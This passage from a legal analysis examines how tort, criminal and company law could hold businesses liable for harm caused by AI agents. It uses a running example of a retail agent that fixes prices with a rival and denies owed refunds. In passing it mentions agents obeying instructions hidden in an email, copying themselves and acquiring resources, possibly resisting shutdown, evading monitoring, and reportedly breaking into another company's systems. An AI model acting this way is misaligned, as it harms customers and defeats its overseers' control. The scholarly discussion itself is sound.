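Even if the agent counted as an employee, the retailer would be liable only for acts within the scope of employment. Under the Restatement (Third), that scope covers work the employer assigned and any course of conduct subject to the employer's control. It excludes an "independent course of conduct" that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Lawyers call this a frolic, and the usual example is a delivery driver who takes the van to visit a friend.

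American courts do not treat software as an employee, so they have not had to decide what would count as a frolic by an AI agent. In 2000 the law professor Margaret Jane Radin wrote, in a passage that Kolt quotes, that outside science fiction a computer "will not embark on a frolic of its own". Kolt points out that she was writing decades before the recent advances in AI.

A job description, instructions and custom define an employee's assigned work. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalents are its goal, any standing instructions, and the tools it can use. An agent with a broad goal therefore has a lot of assigned work. Kolt gives the example of an agent told to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction does not specify the platform, the customers or the kind of transaction. Under agency law, a human agent is expected to fill such gaps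 by reasonably interpreting what the principal wants, and sometimes by asking.

An AI agent that performs its role badly is still doing its assigned work. Desai and Riedl cite a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office. Customers persuaded Claude to sell items at a loss, and it began hoarding tungsten cubes for a fridge meant for snacks and drinks. A human shopkeeper who did this would be bad at the job, but would still be buying and selling stock for the shop.

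The tools a company gives an agent are weaker evidence of what it assigned the agent to do. Giving an agent an email account does not assign it every possible use of email, just as giving a clerk a key to the building does not authorise every use of the building. But the Restatement also includes conduct subject to the employer's control. A deployer can usually record, restrict or stop what its agent does on company systems, so this part of the rule could cover nearly everything the agent does there.

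The exclusion for independent conduct is harder to apply, because it depends on what the employee intended. An AI agent has no personal errands to run, and most of its misconduct will come from pursuing the task too hard or misunderstanding it. If an agent follows instructions that an outsider hid in an email, the closest human comparison is a clerk tricked by a fraudster, and that clerk is still doing the employer's work. Kolt describes research that tests whether AI agents can acquire resources and copy themselves, and this behavior is a better candidate for independent conduct. The exclusion might apply if the retailer's agent used the company's money to rent servers for copies of itself, though probably not if it made the copies to process refunds faster.

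The Restatement (Second) includes a test based on whether it is fair to treat the loss as one of the normal risks of the employer's business. This test suits software better because it does not depend on intention, though people could dispute which risks are normal for a technology that often surprises its users.

In the running example, both acts fall within the scope of employment because the agent was assigned to handle refunds and prices. The employee view also removes the doubt that arises under the tool view about liability for customers' further losses, such as interest on borrowed money. The retailer would be liable for them if a human clerk who handled the claim in the same way would have committed a wrong, however carefully the retailer had chosen and supervised its agent.

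A standing instruction to obey antitrust law would not protect the retailer from liability for the price floor, just as such an instruction gave no protection in the Hilton case. Under Diamantis's approach, a court would look at the emails and the prices that followed. A manager who proposed a floor, accepted a rival's promise and then kept to the deal would plainly have meant to fix prices, so the court would treat the retailer as having meant to do so too. The view would help an English prosecutor less, because the prosecutor would still need a human senior manager.

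### Discipline and correction

Part of the case for respondeat superior is that an employer who has to pay for its employees' misconduct will make them behave better. Kolt's work casts doubt on how well this would apply to AI agents. Companies normally control their workers through incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and Kolt thinks all three may fail with AI agents. He uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify these problems, and does not argue that the law should treat AI agents as employees.

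Bonuses and fines work on people because people want money. An AI agent doesn't want money by default, and developers who made it want money would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to control. Often the problem is competence rather than motivation. An agent may give a customer the wrong policy because the situation was unlike anything in its training data, and a bonus wouldn't prevent that.

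Monitoring is difficult because AI agents can act faster, and in more places, than people can follow. Companies use them partly because they outperform people, which also makes people poor judges of their work. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways. Enforcement is also difficult because fines, prison and disgrace do not deter software that does not value money, freedom or reputation. A company can switch an agent off, but this may harm the company if an important operation depends on the agent, and Kolt raises the possibility that some agents will be able to resist.

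Desai and Riedl are more optimistic. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid, and look to software engineering for ways to avoid them. An AI agent reaches other systems through APIs, the interfaces programs use to make requests of each other, and these can limit what the agent can do. Developers can also train models to refuse harmful requests. Desai and Riedl think some of these controls are arguably stronger than any discipline the law can impose on a human agent, and that software could be easier to monitor than people. Kolt agrees that AI agents can automatically keep records far more detailed than an employee's.

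Kolt's doubts about incentives and enforcement only slightly weaken the employee view, because the company is what has to respond to the penalty. The retailer can require human approval before its agent refuses a refund, or stop it emailing competitors, and neither step depends on the agent fearing punishment. The monitoring problem is more serious, because the retailer cannot correct a price agreement it has not noticed, and the agreement would probably appear in its accounts as higher profits.

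### Intention and design

Brady objects that an AI system carries out instructions and optimises for the goals it receives, but does not intend to benefit the company in the human sense. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, raise the wider problem that a rule based on intention might protect anyone who uses an AI agent to do something the rule forbids. Kolt summarises their solution as having the law either ascribe intentions to AI agents or apply objective standards to what the agents do.

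A court could adapt the requirement of intent to benefit by looking at the goal the company assigned. An agent that fixes prices because it was told to maximise margin is working neither against the company nor for itself. But this would be a new rule. Diamantis's benefit test does not establish it, because that test concerns whether the company benefits from the algorithm in general, while criminal liability depends on what the employee was trying to achieve with a particular act. American courts are supposed to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so Congress might have to make the change.

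Brady's other objection is that an AI system's conduct cannot be separated from the company's own design. Brady argues that the comparison with a rogue employee fails because an AI system extends what the company wants, while an employee may go against it. This applies best to the systems Brady has in mind, which companies build for themselves and run on closed networks. Many deployers buy their agents from a developer and had no part in designing the model. And if the conduct were the company's own design, the company would deserve more blame than an employer whose clerk had disobeyed. Brady accepts much of this and wants the law to treat AI as part of the "corporate collective" and count its information towards what the company knows. Diamantis took a similar position in 2020, before he turned to the comparison with employees.

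### Liability for a careful company

Under respondeat superior, a retailer that tested its agent for months pays the same damages as one that never tested it. This can seem unfair, and a rival view would make liability depend on the company's precautions. Lior defends the strict rule because customers cannot protect themselves against a system they know little about, while the company can improve it, insure it and decide how much to use it. A rule based on carelessness gives the company less reason to limit its use, because a company that takes reasonable care does not have to pay for the harm that remains, however widely it uses the system.

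Legislatures sometimes limit liability to protect a useful industry. In 1986 Congress did this for vaccine makers and set up a fund for people injured by vaccines. Lior argues that a fund can compensate victims but gives manufacturers little reason to make their products safer.

Her argument works better for damages than for punishment. One faulty agent can repeat an error in every branch of a chain on the same afternoon, and a prosecutor weighing how widespread the wrongdoing was could take that single mistake for misconduct throughout the company.

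Even if an AI agent counts as an employee, courts would need a standard of care for its conduct, because many civil wrongs require the employee to have been careless. Under the Restatement, a human agent must show the care that agents normally show in similar circumstances, and more if the agent has special skills. Kolt worries that a similar rule for AI would discourage well-resourced developers from building specialised agents, because those agents would face the higher standard. The work would then be left to firms that would do it less safely.

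Diamantis has continued to look for a better model. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), he sets out criteria that include good outcomes, a realistic chance of adoption and explainability, and concludes that most available models of vicarious liability fail them. In 2025 he published an article on a negligence standard for AI.

### Keeping a distance from the agent

Calling software an agent may also help companies distance themselves from it. Kolt warns that if liability depended on who was to blame, developers and deployers could point to the agent's autonomy, and that a naive use of agency law could make this worse. He quotes Matthew Oliver, who argues that because a principal's liability depends on control, operators could "avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Desai and Riedl worry that importing agency law's idea of an agent as a person's representative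 helps those who want to argue that software has general intelligence or even consciousness.

Diamantis and Lior both treat the agent's status as a reason to make the company pay, not as an excuse for it. But Oliver's argument applies to Diamantis's definition because it requires a company to exercise substantial control. A retailer that gave its agent a goal and never checked on it again might claim to have exercised very little control.

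Courts could address this by asking what the company had the power to control. The Restatement describes agency in terms of the principal's right of control, and an employer who never supervises a clerk still has that right. On this reading, a retailer that could have read its AI agent's emails or switched the agent off would be the agent's employer even if it did neither. The control test would still not cover a company that had given up the power to intervene. Kolt's own criterion would handle that case better, because it assigns liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

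## The view that the company's own precautions should be judged

Kolt's criterion assigns liability to whoever could have prevented the harm, so it works whether an AI agent is a tool or an employee. A third view bases a company's liability on what precautions it could have taken. A court trying the retailer would ask how the company chose, instructed and tested its agent, and who checked the results. Any fault would lie in how the company had organised itself, so nobody would have to find a guilty employee or decide whether software can intend anything.

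Courts already ask some of these questions in civil cases, as the tribunal did when it found Air Canada careless. Supporters of this view want criminal courts to ask them too, and civil courts to ask them even when no individual did anything wrong. The UK and Australia already have laws that take a similar approach, though their parliaments wrote them with human wrongdoers in mind.

### The UK offence of failing to prevent fraud

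A company commits a failure-to-prevent offence when someone acting for it commits a crime and the company cannot show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. The UK has three such offences, which cover bribery, the facilitation of tax evasion, and fraud. According to Latham & Watkins' *Comparison of UK "Failure to Prevent" Offences* (2024), the bribery and tax offences apply to companies and partnerships of any size, while the fraud offence applies only to large ones. The fraud offence, in section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, came into force on 1 September 2025.

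A company counts as large if it met two of three conditions in the previous financial year: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet total above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. For a parent company, the figures are those of the whole group. Only people with contracts of service count as employees, so a retailer that replaced most of its staff with AI agents could fall below 250, though its turnover and assets would probably keep it within the Act.

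The prosecution must then show that a person "associated with" the company committed a fraud listed in the Act. Employees, agents and subsidiaries are associated with the company, as is anyone else who performs services for it or on its behalf. A court decides whether someone performs such services by looking at all the circumstances, not only the formal relationship. One listed offence is fraud by false representation, in which a person dishonestly makes a statement that they know is or might be untrue, intending to make a gain or cause a loss.

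The associated person must also have intended to benefit the company, directly or indirectly, or a client they were serving on the company's behalf. If the fraud was meant to help a client at the company's expense, the company is not guilty.

Nobody in management needs to have known about the fraud. Once the prosecution has proved the fraud beyond reasonable doubt, the company must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that at the time it had the prevention procedures that it was reasonable to expect in all the circumstances, or that it was reasonable for it to have none. In practice the offence punishes carelessness and makes the company prove that it was careful, although lawyers often call this strict liability. The penalty is a fine.

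In *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, Horder (2025) argues that Parliament should have gone further and made failure to prevent serious crime a general principle of corporate liability. He also objects to the size limit, because a small start-up can commit or fail to prevent an enormous fraud.

Enforcement has been mixed. At a July 2026 event described in Red Lion Chambers' *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026), a speaker from the Serious Fraud Office said the bribery offence had brought the Treasury more than £1 billion since 2015. The money came from deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors suspend a charge while the company meets agreed conditions. The fraud offence is much newer, and shortly before the senior-manager rule widened in June 2026, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported no prosecutions of companies under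 the 2023 Act. The director of the Serious Fraud Office has since named the fraud offence an enforcement priority, according to the Edinburgh Chamber of Commerce.

### Whether an AI agent can be an associated person

The retailer's agent performs services for the retailer, but the Act's test, which requires a court to look at all the circumstances, applies to a "person". Transparency International UK describes the associated persons in the bribery offence as "individuals and entities", and software is neither in the legal sense. A court would be reluctant to stretch the word "person" to cover software in a criminal statute with no sign that Parliament wanted it to.

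Even if a court did so, the associated person must have committed fraud, which requires dishonesty and knowledge. The best worked example of how the offence applies to AI, in WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026), therefore depends on a human being. A listed company uses AI to draft an announcement before its half-year results, and the draft describes a big project as a signed, profitable contract. The finance director knows that negotiations are continuing but approves the draft without qualification, hoping to lift the share price and assuming the company can blame the software if anyone complains. The negotiations then collapse.

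WilmerHale thinks the error's origin in the AI system would be largely irrelevant. Investigators would focus on what the director knew when approving the text, whether ordinary decent people would call the approval dishonest, and whether the director had prompted the system for something upbeat. Training on the limits of AI could count against the director by showing that the director knew the draft might be wrong.

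On this analysis, the offence as it stands could be easier to use against a company that supervises its AI agents than against one that does not. WilmerHale sensibly advises companies to have a human check AI-written statements before release, but the checker is also the person whose dishonesty a prosecutor could prove. If a company lets its agent publish statements without review, its controls are worse, yet the prosecutor may have nobody to accuse. A developer that runs an agent for the company is a legal person and might count as associated with the company, but the prosecution would then have to prove that someone at the developer committed fraud.

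### Reading a company's purpose from its systems

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code Act 1995, a company itself has the state of mind required for an offence, such as intent, if it authorised or permitted the offence. One way to prove this is to show that its corporate culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach. A prosecutor could point to bonuses that rewarded illegal sales, for example, without showing that any director approved of them. But this provision covers only the company's state of mind. A separate rule attributes physical acts to the company, and it refers to employees, agents and officers, so an AI agent raises the same difficulty as in the UK.

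Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, has a theory called "systems intentionality" that applies more directly to automated conduct (Bant 2025, *Rethinking Corporate Groups*). She argues that because a company has no mind of its own, it shows what it knows and intends through the systems, policies and practices it runs. Her usual illustration is a cook following a cake recipe. The cook intends to bake a cake whether a hand or a food processor beats the eggs, and even if a hired helper beats them while secretly hoping to ruin the cake.

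If the cook claims to be making a cake but produces pancakes, Bant would presume that the cook meant to make pancakes and require the cook to prove a mistake. The cook might do so by pointing to a broken food processor. But if the cook keeps producing pancakes and never changes the recipe, the excuse stops being believable. In the same way, a company that runs a system always intends to engage in the conduct. To decide whether the company also intended the results, a court looks at the system's features, including default settings, missing steps and how the company responded when things went wrong.

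The High Court of Australia considered this theory in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). According to *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* (Bant, 2024), a vocational college earned public money for every student still enrolled on a set date, even if the student never did any work. Recruiters on commission signed people up with pressure tactics and "free" laptops, and many did not realise they were taking on a large debt. The college at first checked that students understood the cost and could do the course, and about half of them withdrew before the date. It then removed the checks. Its income from the scheme rose from A$326,125 in August 2015 to about A$18.9 million in December.

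The college said that it had not intended the recruiters' misconduct and that its enrolment process was merely imperfect. All the judges found that it had acted unconscionably, in breach of Australian consumer law. Two of them, Justices Gordon and Edelman, used reasoning consistent with Bant's theory to find that it had done so knowingly. The college must have known why the checks existed, so removing them showed what it intended.

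The case is good evidence that a court can find a company's purpose without finding a guilty manager. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, because the case was civil, the wrongdoers were human recruiters, and people at the college had decided to remove the checks. Justice Edelman also referred to systems built with the authority of senior people. Bant considers this too narrow because harmful practices can develop without anyone approving them.

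Bant includes automated tools. She would infer the company's intentions from the tool's settings and parameters, and she insists that code "has no autonomy in decision-making". That suits a pricing program whose rules somebody wrote, but an AI agent with the goal of maximising margin could pursue it in many ways, including fixing prices with a rival. If it did so, one could say either that it worked as designed or that it malfunctioned. Bant's rule on proof helps because the retailer would have to show that the agent malfunctioned. The retailer might manage this the first time, especially if it had forbidden contact with competitors. It would have little chance if the agent had been making such deals for a year and the emails were in a log that staff were supposed to read.

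Horder is unconvinced by theories of this kind. He argues that a bad practice in one part of a firm may be unlike everything else the firm does, in which case a conviction for intentional wrongdoing would misdescribe the firm. He also argues that a culture or system is a continuing state of affairs, whereas fraud or bribery is an act at a particular time, so a bad culture may explain the act but cannot be the act. He would use evidence about culture and procedures to excuse companies, as section 199 does, and not to convict them.

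His objection about labels seems stronger than his objection about acts. An AI agent's emails are acts at a particular time, so a prosecutor already has the acts and lacks the state of mind, which Bant's theory supplies. But a company with slack controls is usually careless, and calling it an intentional price-fixer would need more evidence than the slackness. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, uses the theory more modestly, suggesting that a developer with a poor safety culture and little testing could have a reckless corporate state of mind. He accepts that the law would have to change to allow this.

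### A new offence for harm by AI systems

Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, would remove the need to find a state of mind. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe 2026) proposes a crime modelled on section 199. He made the proposal after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. He argues that a person who did the same would have committed a series of crimes.

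The prosecution would have to prove two elements:

- An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute. The system need not have known or intended anything.
- The defendant developed and deployed the system. Using it internally would count as deployment.

The company would then have a defence if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Slabe calls this a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed, and says a prosecution would become "a trial of the safeguards". He puts the burden on the company because it holds the evidence.

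Slabe admires Diamantis's plan to treat AI as an employee, but gives three reasons for preferring a new offence to an extended respondeat superior. First, a company's precautions have no bearing on its guilt under respondeat superior. Second, an AI system has no state of mind. Diamantis would infer one from a pattern of harmful conduct, but Slabe thinks such a pattern may be difficult and expensive to prove. Third, under the new offence, prosecutors would only have to prove harm and its connection to the company's system. They would not have to fit what the software did into the definition of a crime written for people.

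The argument about precautions is persuasive for criminal punishment, although American prosecutors can already consider safeguards when deciding whether to charge. The argument about proving harm has a problem that Slabe does not discuss. A retailer's agent could cause a rival heavy losses by charging less, which is legal and good for customers. Existing crimes distinguish wrongful harm from the ordinary harm of competition, so a statute that did not rely on them would need its own way to make that distinction.

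Slabe's second element also makes the offence narrower than it first appears, because it requires that the defendant "developed and deployed" the system. That describes OpenAI but not a shop that buys an agent from a developer, so the offence would not cover most deployers. Parliament or Congress could replace "and" with "or", but would then have to decide what precautions to expect of a company that cannot inspect the model it uses.

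The idea has some precedent in American law. Slabe notes that Congress has made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, and TD Bank pleaded guilty in a case about such failures in 2024. Slabe's proposed offence, however, would not require wilfulness.

### Companies at fault without a person at fault

For civil claims, Petrin recommends a similar change. Courts in Canada and the UK have traditionally derived a company's fault from an individual's, but Petrin would give the company its own duty to use AI safely. A court would ask whether the enterprise as a whole met an objective standard of care, and the claimant would not have to show which engineer or manager made the mistake.

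Petrin finds some support in American cases that rely on collective knowledge, or "collective scienter". This helps when one employee knew that the agent was emailing a competitor and another knew that prices had stopped falling, but not when nobody knew either fact. Petrin's proposal relies mainly on the objective standard, which can establish only that a company was careless.

That leaves offences that require intent or knowledge, which Petrin counts among the rare real gaps. He cites *Lawless Agents*, an unpublished manuscript by Peter Wills and Noam Kolt, for this point and also lists it among proposals for targeted new statutory offences. Krook cites the manuscript to support his claim that AI agents would already have broken many laws if they were human.

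### Careful companies and uncompensated victims

The main alternative to judging a company's precautions is strict liability, under which the company is liable for harm however careful it was. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has argued for strict liability in civil claims against developers of the most advanced AI. In Slabe's summary, Weil classes building such systems with dangerous activities like keeping wild animals, so the developer should pay for any damage the systems cause.

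The choice between these rules matters most when a company did everything it reasonably could and its agent still hurt someone.

| Rule | The careful company | The victim |
|---|---|---|
| Strict civil liability | Pays for the harm | Receives compensation |
| Civil liability for carelessness | Pays nothing | Bears the loss |
| Strict criminal liability | Gets a conviction and a fine | Receives nothing from the fine |
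| Failure-to-prevent offence | Goes free if it proves its precautions | Receives nothing from the acquittal |

Petrin opposes strict liability as a general rule because AI is not dangerous in itself and its risks depend on how it is used. A system that suggests shoe sizes and one that drives a lorry do not obviously belong under the same rule. He would accept strict liability for narrow, specified applications. He also cites earlier research that cast doubt on whether strict liability for corporate harm delivers the efficiency and fairness its supporters promise.

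Slabe is sympathetic to Weil's view when the aim is compensation, and rejects strict liability only for serious crimes. A conviction is a public condemnation, and it would mean less if courts convicted companies that could prove they had done everything right. He adds that activities under strict liability usually have a narrow benefit. He argues that deterring useful AI could do society a great deal of harm, while deterring some transport of nuclear waste does little.

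That last argument is less convincing than the one about condemnation. If AI agents are as beneficial as Slabe expects, companies should be able to pay for the damage out of their profits, and leaving victims to bear it would make them subsidize the companies. Lior's point about quantity applies too, since a company that pays only when it is careless has little reason to use a risky agent less often. Victims may also get less protection than the wild-animal comparison suggests. Krook considers a similar rule for users of AI agents and concludes that it would probably depend in practice on whether the user knew the agent was dangerous, so the first victim of an agent with a clean record might get nothing.

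The law could use both kinds of rule, making a company compensate its customers for harm its agent causes but convicting it only if its precautions were poor. That seems better than using one rule for both purposes, because compensation is about who should bear a loss and punishment is about who deserves blame.

### What counts as reasonable

If companies are to be judged on whether they took reasonable precautions, someone has to say what those precautions are. The 2023 Act requires the government to publish guidance on prevention procedures, and the Home Office has done so for large organisations. WilmerHale suggests more specific steps for AI. It says a company should record where it uses AI, make a senior manager accountable for the riskier uses, train the people who approve AI-written material, and have them check that material against the underlying documents. The company should also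 keep prompts, drafts and approvals, test its controls against realistic failures, and review the risks again whenever the model or its use changes materially.

The last item is the hardest to satisfy because developers release new models every few months, and a test on the old model may reveal little about the new one. Under the Act, courts judge procedures as they stood when the fraud took place. This protects a company from hindsight, but it also means the company cannot rely on precautions it took a year earlier with a different model.

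Professional standards could fill the gap, but Krook describes a weakness in them when discussing English negligence law. A professional is usually not negligent if a responsible body of colleagues would have done the same, provided the practice stands up to logical scrutiny. If every retailer let its agents email competitors unsupervised, that should not make the practice reasonable. The field is also so young that a judge may have no settled practice to scrutinise.

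The courts have also given little guidance on which precautions are reasonable. The large sums from the bribery offence came through negotiated agreements, and WilmerHale sees a meaningful difference between a company accepting the facts in a negotiation and a prosecutor having to prove every element to a jury. If prosecutors enforce the fraud offence the same way, many cases may settle without a court ruling on what reasonable AI controls are.

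Companies might then be judged by their paperwork. WilmerHale observes that failure-to-prevent cases often depend on what the company can show afterwards, so a company that bears the burden of proof has good reason to collect documents. Some of these would be useful. For example, a full record of an agent's emails lets someone find the illegal one. But a signed approval form proves only that someone signed it, and WilmerHale warns that checking AI text can become a "passive formality" when the draft already looks complete.

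Bant points out that formal policies can differ sharply from daily practice, and she would judge the system that the company actually ran. The British statute has no equivalent, but a court could apply the same idea to the reasonable-procedures defence. It could ask whether a review policy existed, how often human reviewers had rejected the agent's decisions, and what the company did after a rejection. A reviewer's approval of 10,000 refund refusals in a day would then be evidence against the retailer.

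### The retailer's precautions

In the running example, the agent told customers they had no right to refunds that the retailer owed them. If a clerk had done this knowingly to save the retailer money, it could have been fraud by false representation, and a large retailer would have needed the reasonable-procedures defence. When an AI agent does it, section 199 applies only if some person was dishonest. A manager who read the complaints, understood what was happening and let it continue might count as dishonest, but one who never read them would not.

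The Australian approach would reach further. If the retailer had once had staff review refused refunds, found that the reviews cost it money and stopped them, the case would closely resemble the college's. If it had never thought of reviewing them, its conduct would look more like carelessness, at least until the complaints arrived. Either way, the customers could claim their refunds without proving fault. For further losses such as interest, Petrin's approach would require them to prove that the retailer's organisation fell below a reasonable standard, but not who was to blame.

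Section 199 would not apply to the price floor, because price-fixing is not among the frauds the Act lists. Bant's theory would let a court consider together the retailer's choices to set a goal of maximum margin, give the agent an email account that could reach competitors, and leave its messages unchecked. These choices show that the retailer took a serious risk, but not quite that it meant to fix prices, unless it saw the deal or its effects and left the agent running.

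An offence like Slabe's, extended to companies that buy their agents, would avoid that problem. The prosecution would have to prove that the agreement had cost customers more than the statutory threshold, and the retailer would have to justify its precautions. It would struggle to do so if it had never blocked its agent from emailing competitors, a cheap precaution against an obvious danger. A retailer that had blocked those emails, sampled the agent's decisions and investigated odd prices might be acquitted even if its agent had found another way to collude. Its customers would still have overpaid, and would need a separate civil rule to get their money back.

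## Directors' decisions to use AI and the business judgment rule

When a court fines the retailer for poor precautions, shareholders who never chose the agent pay. The railroad raised the same objection in 1909. One response is to hold the people who run the firm responsible. They choose the agent, set its goal, decide which systems it can reach, and can switch it off. Unlike an AI agent, they also have salaries and reputations to lose.

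Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor who has studied AI agents running simulated vending machines, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* that the most straightforward answer may be to hold the managers who oversee the software responsible for what it does. This assumes that they will supervise it, but he added that many of the promised efficiencies would disappear if a person had to be involved in every decision.

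That cost depends on how strict the rule is. A manager who had to answer for everything the agent did would have good reason to check all of it, while one who had to answer only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented could set limits in advance, check a sample and approve the unusual cases. For example, the retailer might let its agent grant refunds on its own and have staff review only refusals above $100.

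US company law is less demanding of directors than either of these rules. The business judgment rule applies to their decision to use AI, while the duty of oversight, often called the Caremark duty, applies to the supervision that follows.

### How the rule works

Many large US companies incorporate in Delaware, and its courts have done the most to shape the business judgment rule. Directors there owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. Loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of their own, and care means informing themselves before they decide. If a shareholder sues over a decision, the court presumes that the directors acted in good faith, were properly informed and had no conflict of interest. Unless the shareholder disproves one of these, the court will not ask whether the decision was wise.

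The usual justification for the business judgment rule is that business is uncertain, so a sensible decision can still turn out badly. Judges already know the result when they review a decision, and directors who expected to pay for every failure would avoid risks that shareholders want them to take.

To show that directors were not properly informed, a shareholder must prove gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. The classic example is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 1985. The board of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, had approved its sale at a meeting of about two hours. The directors had heard a 20-minute talk from the chief executive, but had no valuation study and had not read the merger agreement. Although the sale price was well above the market price, the court found the directors grossly negligent because they had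 not informed themselves of "all material information reasonably available to them".

The ruling alarmed directors, and in 1986 Delaware's legislature gave companies a way to protect them. Under section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation*, a company's certificate of incorporation can include an exculpation clause, which removes directors' liability for damages for breaching the duty of care. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, a knowing violation of the law or an improper personal benefit. Directors of a company with this clause would usually owe no damages even for a grossly careless decision to buy an AI agent.

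Officers, such as the chief executive, get less protection. A company can exculpate them too, but not from claims brought by the company or on its behalf, including derivative suits. This matters for AI agents because an executive often chooses the agent, and the board may never discuss it. An executive who was grossly careless in buying an agent could therefore owe damages even if the directors who approved the purchase would not.

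### Deploying an agent in the business

Directors' duties concerning AI involve at least three kinds of decision, and the business judgment rule applies differently to each. A company may deploy an agent in its business, as the retailer did. Its directors may rely on AI output when they make a decision themselves. Or they may hand a decision over to an AI system.

Deploying an agent is an ordinary business decision, like moving a call centre abroad. Directors need to know what the agent will do, what could go wrong and what the company has done about it, but they do not have to understand the model's mathematics. Petrin suggests that they can learn which risks matter from the cases customers and others have brought against companies. After *Moffatt*, for instance, a board could hardly say it was unforeseeable that a chatbot might give customers wrong information. Petrin thinks managers should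 consider economic, mental and physical harm from the start, and evaluate the system's reliability and safeguards before using it.

The rule protects only decisions, so the presumption applies if the retailer's board discussed whether its agent should have an email account and decided that it should. If the agent had an account by default and nobody thought about it, the directors made no judgment for a court to defer to. A shareholder would then have to argue that they failed in their duty of oversight, which is also very hard to prove.

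### Relying on AI output in the boardroom

Directors rarely gather information themselves. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* makes them "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, on information presented by its officers, employees or board committees, or on information presented by "any other person" on matters the director reasonably believes are within that person's professional or expert competence. That person must also have been chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf. *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (Uebler, 2020) mentions lawyers, economists, investment bankers and professors among the experts on whom directors often rely.

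Petrin concludes that an AI system falls outside the section because it is not an officer, an employee, a committee or any other kind of person. The law firm Goodwin (2026), in *Governing the Board’s Own Use of AI*, points to a reason beyond the wording: directors can vet and question a human source, who has duties and a professional reputation at stake, and company records come with internal controls. The raw output of an AI tool has neither safeguard.

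The gap in section 141(e) is probably narrower than it sounds. If a finance director uses AI to draft a report, checks it and presents it to the board, the section should apply because an officer has presented the report. It would not cover a director who pastes the board papers into a chatbot and reads only the summary. That director has not necessarily breached any duty, because the business judgment rule still applies without section 141(e), but would find it harder to show that the decision was informed.

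If the law counted AI agents as employees for every purpose, directors could claim full protection under section 141(e) for relying in good faith on an agent's report about its own work. Diamantis proposes the employee label only for harm that the company's algorithms cause, and a court that adopted his proposal would have good reason not to extend it to section 141(e).

Petrin notes that directors may not know how an AI tool was designed and what data was used, whether it had accurate and complete information, or what reasoning and alternatives lay behind its answer. He would adapt the conditions for relying on human experts, so directors should choose the tool with reasonable care, make sure the query is within its competence, and use the output in good faith. They should also test the output against their own knowledge and other sources. It is hard to know whether a query is within a general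 chatbot's competence, since the chatbot will answer almost anything fluently.

### The Australian casino case

The first judgment to comment directly on directors' use of AI may be *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier* (2026), from the Federal Court of Australia. The commission (ASIC), which regulates Australian companies, sued eleven directors and executives of Star Entertainment, a casino group. According to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, the case concerned the risks of money laundering and criminal activity, including the casino's dealings with Suncity, a company that brought in wealthy gamblers. Two executives admitted breaches before the trial. The court found that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had also breached their duties, but cleared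 the seven non-executive directors. Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues (2026) report in *ASIC v Bekier* that in June 2026 the court ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and Martin A$400,000, and disqualified them for six and seven years respectively.

AI came up because the directors had so much to read. According to Clayton Utz's *The role of AI in corporate governance*, they argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to review hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when some critical papers arrived only minutes before it began. Justice Michael Lee had some sympathy. In passages quoted in the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *AI and board reporting*, he compared modern board papers to "an electronic publishing project". But he held that directors cannot use the volume of paper as an excuse, because boards control what they receive.

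Lee accepted that AI might help with the problem. He thought it would be naive to deny that many directors already use it informally to prepare for meetings, and he wanted boards to adopt policies on this rather than "just wink at informal 'shadow' use". In a passage that Petrin quotes, Lee said that using AI summaries as a substitute for careful reading "would warrant caution". He said that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment".

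These remarks are dicta, meaning that the judge did not need them to decide the case and later courts do not have to follow them. The case was about how people responded to warnings of money laundering, and its outcome did not depend on anyone's use of an AI summary. The legal standard also differs from Delaware's. According to the judgment's headnote, reproduced in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment) [2026] FCA 196* (2026), the Australian statute requires the care and diligence that a reasonable person would exercise in the same position. A public regulator can enforce it with penalties. A director who only skims AI summaries therefore runs a greater legal risk in Australia than in Delaware, where a shareholder would have to prove gross negligence and overcome an exculpation clause.

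### A chief executive's ChatGPT plan

The Delaware Court of Chancery's ruling in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026) involves an executive's use of AI, though it is not about the business judgment rule. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in operational control, and Krafton could dismiss them only for cause.

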